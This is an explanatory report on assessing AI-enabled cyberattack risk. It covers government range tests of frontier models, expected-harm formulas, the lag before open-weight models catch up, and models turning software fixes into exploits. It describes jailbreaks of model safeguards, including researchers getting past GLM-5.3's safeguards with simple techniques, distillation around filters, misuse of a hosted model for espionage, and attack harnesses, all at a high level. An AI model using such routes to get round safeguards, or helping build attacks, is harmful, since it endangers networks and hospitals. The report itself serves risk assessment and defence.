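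| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

Mathur reports the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Twelve successes in twelve runs put the true success rate above about 78 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but only for this network and starting point.

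A fault in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers. AISI describes this as "assumed compromise", meaning the test began roughly where an intruder would be after getting through the outer defences. An assessor can therefore learn little about initial access from the result. AISI plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network in the next version.

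Other conditions also favoured the models. The network's computers had automated protection, but no security team watched the network or responded to alarms. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked fixes released from September 2026 onwards. The models' own safeguards were also off. Those safeguards would hinder an ordinary customer more than someone who steals a model or trains its safeguards away. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in the company's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed cyber requests that used tricks to get past its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

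The test was harder than an ordinary attack in some ways, because the simulated company had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that intruders look for. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also said that many real networks may be less secure than this one, and thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves.

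AISI did not measure how much the models help a human attacker. $168 and a day of waiting would be trivial for the hospital gang, so a model that works alone could help them a great deal.

### Checking a developer's claim

Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in finding and exploiting flaws, but sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on finding flaws separately from the evidence on writing exploits for them, because these are different skills.

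For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Epoch found that some sceptics had seen no gap because they used scores from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Others had relied on tests where both models were already close to the maximum score.

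Epoch had no test of finding software flaws that was still hard enough, so it used public records instead. Disclosures of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the extra money could explain much of the increase. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw in selected code is easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, which is heavily checked software that many AI tools had already scanned.

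Epoch concluded that the claim about exploits holds up, but that the practical gain in finding flaws is unclear, apart from fewer false alarms and better judgement of how serious a flaw is. Someone would have to give an older model and Mythos Preview the same budget and code to resolve the remaining doubt. Epoch's check was only partly independent, since many of its scores came from the developers' own reports. A hospital also can't work out how much more likely an attack has become from the fact that a model is seven months ahead of a trend.

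### From test results to expected harm

Getting from a capability to a risk takes a formula. For one type of attack:

Expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

If an attack has several independent steps, its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Five steps with a 0.5 chance each give 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. In the table, 20 groups each make five attempts a year, and each success causes $2 million of damage (all figures are invented).

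| Case | Chance of success | Successes a year | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five steps at 0.5 | 3.1% | 3.1 | $6.3 million |
| One step raised to 0.9 | 5.6% | 5.6 | $11.3 million |
| All five steps raised to 0.9 | 59% | 59 | $118 million |
| All five steps at 0.5, twice as many attempts | 3.1% | 6.3 | $12.5 million |

Helping attackers with a single step almost doubles the harm, while giving the same help with every step multiplies it by nearly nineteen. A model that lets attackers try twice as often without making them more skilful increases the harm slightly more than one that improves a single step.

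Because the steps' chances of success multiply, a step's proportional improvement matters more than its gain in percentage points. If four steps each have a 90 per cent chance of success and the fifth has a 1 per cent chance, the attack succeeds about 0.7 per cent of the time. Raising the fifth step to 10 per cent brings that to 6.6 per cent, whereas making the other four certain brings it to 1 per cent.

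Independence is the weakest assumption, because the same skills help at several steps. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and have a 90 per cent chance of success at each step, while the other half have a 10 per cent chance. The average for each step is 50 per cent, and multiplying that average across five steps gives a 3 per cent chance of completing them all. The true average is almost 30 per cent, because the skilled groups account for nearly all the successes. An assessor can reduce this error by estimating each type of actor separately, or by testing the whole chain at once, as AISI did.

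In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) fill in this formula for nine types of cyberattack. They break each attack into steps from MITRE's catalogue. They first estimate the four factors for attackers who use little or no AI, drawing on threat intelligence and past cases, and an expert reviews the figures. Then they estimate how the factors would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Repeatedly sampling values from these estimates by computer gives a range of yearly economic damage for each scenario.

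The link between benchmark scores and attackers' success comes from judgement. Nine cyber security experts estimated it for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. To cover more scenarios, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts agreed closely with the humans on chances of success, but often predicted much less uplift in quantities such as the number of attackers. They were also more certain than the humans, especially about highly capable AI, but this is a poor reason to trust their estimates.

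Murray and colleagues separate three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift raises the chance that an attack succeeds, volume uplift increases the number of attacks, and target uplift lets attackers go after larger, richer or better-defended victims. The hospital gang might write an exploit that works more often, attack ten hospitals a month instead of one, or move from a small clinic to a national chain. Hospitals would need different defences against each. Installing fixes faster lowers the chance of success, but a sudden rise in attacks can exhaust the people who respond to them even if the success rate stays the same.

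Murray and colleagues estimated that harm was higher with the AI of 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained the increase, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. AI helped attackers most with gaining access, running harmful code and causing the final damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and publish them so that experts can identify which estimates they disagree about.

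The estimates also rose well above the 2025 level in the scenario where AI could do every task in both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues had treated this as a future scenario, but for Cybench it arrived within about six months. By June 2026, according to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview had essentially reached the maximum score on that benchmark. Cybench can no longer distinguish Mythos Preview from anything better, so the model behind these estimates needs harder tests as inputs before anyone can use it to assess newer systems.

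### Setting a threshold in advance

Expected yearly damage is hard to estimate for weapons that could kill many people, because attacks are rare and nobody can test one. Gupta and colleagues, mostly researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, propose deciding before a study what result would count as dangerous. Their framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It specifies who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack the study must cover, and how large an improvement counts as "material uplift". In biology, for example, a non-expert participant must have passed at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the subject.

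One study tested an unreleased model with 527 participants. One group wrote an attack plan using only a search engine on the first day, then revised it with the model on the second. Another group used only the search engine throughout, and a third had the model from the start. This design separately measures how much the model helps people write a plan from scratch and how much it helps them improve an existing one. Experts rated the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which ones had involved the model.

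An improvement on a measure counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least 10 per cent of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. In all four fields, experts judged some of the model's instruction as good as an expert's, in 69 per cent of cases for chemistry and 19 per cent for biology. Good instruction was therefore common where material uplift was absent, possibly because participants could find enough information elsewhere or could not use what the model told them. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer crossed the threshold after further training and better filters.

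A threshold set in advance stops a developer from explaining away an unwelcome result. But this one is strict, because it requires significance in two comparisons after a correction for the number of measures. That reduces false alarms but makes real uplift easier to miss, which is surely the worse error when the decision is about mass-casualty weapons. Another criterion is too easy to meet. It counts a plan if the model used at least one instructional word and one technical word in a single answer, and at least 96 per cent of plans in every field passed.

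Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings are predictions. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives a reason for caution, since even experts and experienced forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would complete its tasks. Amazon also tested its own model against limits that its researchers had helped choose, but the written criteria allow another group to repeat the study.

### Whether a test can show that a model is safe

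David Krueger objects that tests can reveal danger but never establish safety. One working exploit proves that a model can write one, but a failed attempt may only mean that the evaluator used poor instructions, stopped too early or tested the wrong thing.

AISI's own results support him. Other models failed all ten attempts at Cooling Tower, one of AISI's earlier simulated networks. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A later version of Mythos Preview solved the network in three of ten attempts, and AISI observed that revising an existing model can change estimates of what the best systems can do. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* recounts that the institute has had to keep building harder tests since 2023. Zero Energy was solved sooner than the institute expected.

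Failure on an easy enough test does count as evidence that a model lacks a capability. If a model with a large budget and expert help fails at a task simpler than any step of an attack, it is unlikely to be able to carry out the attack. In 2024, AISI published a template for using this argument to make the case that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. The argument was convincing for weak models. Developers of the leading models can no longer use it for cyberattacks, though it may still work for smaller systems or for harms that require more than a computer.

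Another reply is that a large enough trial can put an upper limit on uplift, and an assessor can then ask whether the harm would be tolerable at that limit, without needing proof that harm is impossible. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate suggests that those models are unlikely to improve novices' performance on a typical task by more than 2.6 times. This is useful despite the null result, but it applies only to the people, tools and tasks in the trial. An assessor has to allow for skilled users and better tools, and repeat the test when the model changes. Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

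Krueger's point remains strongest for attack routes that assessors don't know about. For known routes, a model that passes a test for a dangerous capability may still be safe to offer if safeguards and outside defences stop the attack at a later step. The developer then has to test those protections as rigorously as it tested the model. Zero Energy could not do that because nobody was watching the network.

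## How long until others have the same capability

The hospital gang can't use a model that only its developer and a few chosen partners can access. It has to wait until the capability is available somewhere else, and that wait is Tc in the exposure calculation. Researchers usually measure it as the capability lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best closed models and in open-weight ones. An adversary may get the capability sooner, because open-weight release is only one way it spreads.

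### Six routes

| Route | What sets the pace | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Independent development | Training costs, money and skilled staff | Rival developers, later smaller ones |
| Release of open weights | A developer's decision | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Training on another model's outputs | How many useful answers the copier can collect | The copier and its customers |
| Theft of weights | The developer's security | The thief and anyone he gives a copy |
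| Misuse of hosted access | Safeguards and checks on customers | Anyone who can get an account |
| Better tooling around older models | How fast people improve the software around a model | Anyone who can use the older model |

Independent development can be quick when a developer already has a good model to build on. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's statement that both use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training", the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that this training included practice on security tasks in controlled environments.

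*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model first and held the weights back for two weeks. It then published them under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. OpenAI had tried a longer delay in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November. In August, two researchers from Brown University published their own replica of the largest version, so OpenAI's staged release delayed public access to a comparable model by about six months rather than nine.

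Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, saves a follower some of the work of discovering how to get good answers. In July 2026 the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, of using Anthropic's Fable in this way to improve its model Kimi K3. The accusation is unproven, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that it would explain why Kimi K3 was good at general tasks but weak at writing exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a copier could collect few examples of that skill. A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that distilled models never match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the security skills of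 the earlier GLM-5.1. A follower that lacks examples of a skill can also train the skill directly, as Z.ai did.

Theft of a model's weights and misuse of hosted access can both reduce the lag to almost nothing. A thief with the computers to run the model has the capability the day he copies the weights. He has every reason to keep quiet, so comparisons of published models will miss him. Misuse of hosted access requires no theft. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence consultancy Booz Allen, mentions an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in autumn 2025, in which spies used the company's own hosted model to do almost all the work.

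### Why the same capability gets cheaper

Most of these routes get easier with time because the cost of training a model to a given level keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute this to chips that deliver more computation per dollar and algorithms that need less computation for the same result. The cost of training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

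The paper cites estimates that the chips used for machine learning double in performance per dollar about every 24 months, and that the computation needed for a given level of image classification halves every nine months. Together these give:

Halvings of cost per month = 1/24 + 1/9 = 11/72

The cost therefore halves about every 6.5 months. At that rate it would fall about 160-fold in four years, close to the 200-fold fall in the image example.

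Spending on frontier models, by contrast, is rising. The computation used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months since 2010, while the price of computation has halved about every 24 months. Together, these rates imply that the cost of training the largest models doubles about every eight months (1/6 − 1/24 = 1/8 doublings per month). The table applies both rates to a hypothetical model that costs $100 million today.

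| Years from now | Cost of matching today's model | Cost of a new frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $28 million | $283 million |
| 2 | $8 million | $800 million |
| 3 | $2 million | $2.3 billion |

Pilz and colleagues call the first trend the access effect, since more and more people can afford a given level of performance. Under the performance effect, the same budget also buys a better model each year. The biggest spenders benefit from this too, so they can stay ahead even as everyone else reaches the level they had before. Their lead doesn't matter to the gang, which only needs a model good enough to write one exploit, and the price of that fixed level of skill keeps falling.

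At these rates, a follower with a budget of B needs 6.5 × log₂(C/B) months to match a model that cost C. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget waits about 22 months, and one with a hundredth waits about 43. But this formula assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone learns of better methods at the same time, and that each actor can use only what it trains itself. Leaders who spend more each year or keep their methods secret stay ahead for longer. Open weights and distillation shorten the wait, and a criminal with no training budget can download an open-weight model for free on the day it is released.

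Leaders can also lose their advantage if a task has a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that more spending could not produce a useful lead. Some dangerous capabilities may never need a large budget. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3, a language model from the same year.

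### Preventing the spread or preparing for it

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a policy to keep terrorists and criminals from getting AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their policy would track advanced chips, guard the weights of dangerous models, and build safeguards into the models. They worry that existing defences can't reliably stop attacks using these systems, and that a single successful attack might kill thousands or millions of people.

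Helen Toner's reply from the same year, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that concern but rejects the remedy. Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues that a government can track the most advanced systems by watching a few companies with enormous computing clusters. But to keep a fixed level of hacking skill away from everyone, it would have to watch more people every year, because that level keeps getting cheaper to reach. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until the authorities have to inspect anyone who owns a large plot of land. Controls on AI would likewise become more invasive and less effective.

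Toner instead treats the lag as an adaptation buffer. Once a capability has been demonstrated or forecast, governments and companies know roughly what criminals will be able to do later, and can use the interval to train power grid operators, build new security tools or stockpile protective equipment. The buffer gets longer if the capability spreads later or if people see it coming earlier. On this account, a credible forecast two months before the first demonstration helps as much as a two-month delay in the spread, if somebody acts on the forecast.

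She does not claim this will be enough. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive together, or critical infrastructure operators might change too slowly. Someone could also find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. She leaves out the risk of AI systems escaping human control, where she has much less faith in adaptation. She thinks chip export controls may still make sense for limiting who can build frontier models.

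Toner also supports temporary restrictions, and suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation want only a delay of a year or two. She has little disagreement with them. She reads Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as wanting to prevent access indefinitely, and the falling costs are a strong argument against that. Their best reply is that some defences take longer to build than any buffer is likely to last. Toner wrote of lags of "months or years", but the measurements from 2026 are all in months. Companies can take that long to install a single fix, so the buffer might barely cover one round of updates.

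### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by giving it a set of tasks, finding the closed model that did about as well, and counting the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, applied this method to GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

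The main comparison used 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering and attacking websites. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

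AISI also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to work out the steps itself. According to TechInformed, the attack starts with reconnaissance, continues with stealing passwords and moving between machines, and ends with copying out the data. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has done well under half the work.

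Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. That gap is at the upper end of AISI's headline estimate that open models trail by 4 to 7 months. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI's internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The headline slightly overstates how close V4-Pro is to the frontier. On The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it was released, so V4-Pro's lag on long attacks must have been more than seven months. The evidence that the gap has narrowed since 2025 also comes from only two new models. AISI gives less weight to the network results than to the short tasks because it has fewer networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Irregular's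 *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests the second explanation. GLM-5.2 showed technical depth comparable to that of older closed models on bounded tasks, but it solved none of the long scenarios on which those models did better.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The difference matters most to an attacker who makes many attempts, since a thousand runs would cost about $85,000 with Opus and $1,200 with V4-Pro.

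AISI made little effort to get the best out of the open models, which probably makes the lag look slightly too long. The networks had no defenders, and the results apply only to computer security. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against using a single set of benchmarks for every generation of models, because each benchmark suits the models of its own period. Cybench, for example, can no longer separate the best models. AISI chose its 70 tasks to compare new models with old ones, but got the same matches with its full set of 96 tasks and a much larger computing budget.

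Other estimates vary with the measure used. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in security and six months behind overall. Epoch AI's general index had put the average lag of open models at about three months in October 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later analysis by Barry for Epoch, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in security. Developers' own claims are less reliable. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a software test that CAISI wrote, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

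All of these lags are shorter than falling costs alone would suggest. If costs halve every 6.5 months, a follower that catches up in 4 to 7 months would have to spend between half and two-thirds as much on training as the leader did. A follower that spent much less must have had faster methods or another shortcut, such as distillation or a good base model that needed only further training.

### A forecast for Mythos Preview

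Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Adding 4 to 7 months gives a forecast that an open-weight model would match it between early August and early November. AISI warned against reading its result this way, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump and nobody knew whether open models would repeat it. The forecast is still worth checking because planners will make forecasts like it anyway.

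| Open-weight model | Date in 2026 | Months after 7 April | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July (announced) | 3.3 | No complete exploit in 41 tasks; finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts |
| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August (weights released) | 4.7 | Builds complete exploits by itself, according to Anthropic |
| DeepSeek | November (tested) | About 7 | 73% of goals, against 81% for a restricted OpenAI model |

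Kimi K3 came too early to settle how long others will take to reach the same capability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on ExploitBench, in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into exploits. Kimi K3 never reached the highest level, arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models.

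Those leaders were the best models of July, but the forecast is about a model from April. GPT-5.5 came out in April and was the second model to finish The Last Ones. It finished in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Kimi K3 finished in one of ten, which is not a statistically significant difference. By this measure Kimi K3 lagged by about three months, but it was still far behind at writing exploits.

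GLM-5.3 is the better test, though people disagree about what it showed. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, using simple techniques that never worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous. But Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and is sympathetic to them, also says in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures".

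Barry's estimate fits badly with this, because six to seven months before the end of August is around February, when Mythos Preview did not yet exist. The disagreement is probably about what counts as a match. Barry's figure comes from an index of general security skills, while Fasano and colleagues looked at one skill, building a complete exploit without help. Epoch also has evidence on that skill. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to write working Firefox exploits from fixes that had not yet reached users. So the forecast seems right for the capability that made Mythos Preview alarming, but somewhat early for matching its security skills in general.

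In November the evaluation company Vals tested models on two simulated company networks. OpenAI's restricted model GPT-6 Sol Daybreak achieved about 81 per cent of the goals, and DeepSeek's open-weight model 73 per cent. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of WIRED's report, adds that an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

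This looks like a much smaller gap than Kimi K3's in July, but the averages understate the gap in the longer, harder scenario, where the model had to break into one company to reach another. OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 goals there (87 per cent), and DeepSeek's open model achieved 21 (68 per cent). The Geek, a Russian technology site, describes the overall scores as averages of the two tests. If both tests counted equally, DeepSeek's model must have scored about 78 per cent in the easier scenario and OpenAI's about 75, so the open model had caught up on the simpler attack.

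The kind of task explains much of the remaining difference. Vals gave credit for every goal on the way through a network, and a model can reach many of those with known techniques and persistence. ExploitBench's top level counts only a finished exploit for a heavily defended browser. DeepSeek's model was also a different one, tested four months later. The model it was compared with may not have been the strongest available either, since OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a more capable restricted model on 5 November. If the lag is again 4 to 7 months, open models would reach that level between March and June 2027.

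Vals did not report when closed models first reached DeepSeek's score, so its result can't be converted into a lag in months. Someone would have to run Mythos Preview on the same two networks to find out whether DeepSeek had matched it by November.

People also disagree about whether the months of restricted access were worthwhile. In early October Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had been public in April, since little had visibly changed after the release of GLM-5.3. By the end of the month, after a wave of serious flaws had come to light, he largely stood by this but was nervous about it. His evidence was weak from the start, because Anthropic's partners had been fixing flaws for months before GLM-5.3 appeared, and a quiet September might mean that the restricted access had worked.

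### When tooling improves an older model

A model attacks a network through a harness, the software that connects it to tools, records what it has tried and prompts it to try again after a failure. A better harness can improve the performance of a model that has been available for months.

Soon after Mythos Preview was announced, the security researcher Niels Provos reproduced some of its findings using his own harness to manage Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which were both publicly available, according to Aspen Digital. The startup AISLE also claims to have matched or exceeded Mythos Preview's results on some open-source programs with widely available models.

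Provos already knew that there was something to find, which is a large hint. But Opus 4.6 came out in February, so if Provos's setup would have found the same flaws without the hint, the capability to find them was on sale two months before Anthropic announced it, and the lag for those flaws was negative.

Booz Allen's tests are a more direct comparison, because the firm changed the harness and kept the model. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 on the firm's index of attacking ability and came 15th of 18 models. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that a harness built for attacks raised the score by about 67 points, making the model a rival to Mythos. Booz Allen concludes that assessors should judge the whole system and not the model alone. It has not tested open-weight models with harnesses tuned for them, but thinks fully capable combinations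 probably already exist. The firm sells cyber security services, so it would help if someone else repeated the experiment.

Commercial tests suggest smaller but still substantial effects. The security company Semgrep tested how well AI systems find a common type of flaw in web applications. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent, two setups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37 and 28, and Semgrep's own purpose-built system scored between 53 and 61. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that the tools differed as well as the models, so the test is not a clean comparison of models. Still, the results show that a buyer or a thief could gain more from the right tools than from switching between those models.

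This makes it hard to give a single date for the arrival of a capability. The date depends on the model, the harness, the computing budget and the person using them, and each route has its own timetable. Suppose an assessor thinks that four months after a capability appears, the gang has a 20 per cent chance of getting it from a new open-weight model, 15 per cent from better tooling, 10 per cent from a hosted account and 2 per cent from a stolen copy (invented figures). If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one has worked is:

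1 − (0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 40%

An assessor who watched only for new open-weight models would have estimated half that figure. The routes are not really independent, since a better harness would also make a stolen or newly released model more dangerous. But the calculation still shows why a measured lag is a poor way to estimate the earliest date others could have the capability.

Better tooling can also make models that have already been released more capable. A developer that tested an open-weight model in June and found it harmless may have to revise that assessment in December, when someone publishes a new harness, and by then the copies are out of its control. Developers and government institutes therefore have to keep testing old models with new tools, and a developer about to release weights should consider what the model could do with better tools than today's.

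## How long from a software fix to a working attack

Once the hospital gang has a capable model, its only remaining delay is Tb, the time it needs to turn a new software fix into an attack. Software makers planned their updates around specialists who often needed weeks to do this.

### Why a fix reveals the flaw

A software fix usually changes the code at or near the mistake, so anyone who compares the program before and after the fix knows where to look. The comparison is simple for open-source software because the source code is public. With closed-source software, attackers have to compare the compiled programs, which lack the names and structure that make code readable.

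A fix can change very little code. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that attackers could trigger over a network without logging in. The fix changed four lines. Before the fix appeared, an attacker would have had to search the whole kernel for the mistake.

According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Google's researchers also say AI is more useful for N-days than for zero-days because a model working on an N-day has much less to read, mainly the two versions of the code and the maker's notes. In November 2026 they reported finding a system in real use that compared versions of code and then attacked websites still running the old one.

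After locating the flaw, the attacker has to trigger it, usually by making the program crash on demand. A crash proves that he has understood the flaw. He then has to turn the crash into an exploit that gives him control, which is harder because modern software has defences against this. He needs a working exploit before he can begin a campaign against real targets.

Published figures often measure the time to different stages of an attack. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry outbreak of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, a period that includes launching the campaign, and that a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in network equipment, took about two weeks, which does not include any campaign. In a 2020 analysis by the incident-response company Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit.

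### Anthropic's test on Firefox and Windows

The study by Xiao and colleagues, published in June 2026, covers every step up to the finished exploit. The 18 Firefox fixes were all in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages and is a common way into browsers. Each model received the changed lines, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and did not see the original bug report. The researchers also removed the test Mozilla's programmers wrote to check the repair, since it could have shown how to trigger the flaw.

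Six models each had three attempts at each fix, with a limit of three million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. A crash counted only if it happened in the old version and not in the repaired one. An exploit also had to read a secret from a file that JavaScript code cannot normally reach.

For Windows, the researchers chose 21 kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after every model's training data cutoff. This time the models worked without source code, using the compiled programs, an automatic reconstruction of the code and Microsoft's short public notices. Each flaw let someone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it, and only a complete takeover counted as a full exploit.

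| Result | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: flaws triggered, of 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox: exploits | 8 | 2 |
| Windows: flaws triggered, of 21 | 18 | 15 |
| Windows: full exploits | 8 | 0 |

Opus 4.8, the best of the public models, triggered almost as many flaws as Mythos Preview but could rarely exploit them. On Windows, it built several parts of an exploit but could not combine them. The weaker models had already made progress on triggering flaws. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each triggered 13 on Windows, though Opus 4.5 triggered only two in Firefox. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced one Firefox exploit, but only Mythos Preview produced any for Windows.

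Mythos Preview was also more consistent. The researchers gave three models 50 attempts at each Firefox fix. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws on every attempt, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one flaw. An attacker with a consistent model can pay for one attempt instead of dozens.

The model triggered its first Firefox flaw in about 12 minutes and had triggered 13 within 40 minutes. These times come from the fastest of three attempts at each fix, so an attacker would have to run many attempts at once to match them. On Windows, triggering 18 flaws took up to six hours and cost about $2,200. The eight full exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. Preparing the reconstructed code beforehand took the researchers about two more hours for all the files.

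Having a fix to work from may affect the price of an exploit less than these figures suggest. Hackaday reports that in October 2026 an OpenAI system searched the Linux kernel for new flaws, without any fixes to guide it, and produced 948 exploits of a similar kind for about $1,279 each. The comparison is limited, though, because the OpenAI system could choose the easiest of 2,300 candidate flaws while Anthropic's models had a fixed list, and the operating systems and models were different.

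### Comparing the results with update schedules

Mozilla adds a fix to Firefox's public source code before releasing a version that contains it. For the 18 fixes, the median gap was 19 days. In that time, attackers can study the fix, but ordinary users can't install it. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview could have had its first exploit 18 days before the repaired Firefox 148 came out. Mozilla has since moved its small releases from monthly to roughly weekly.

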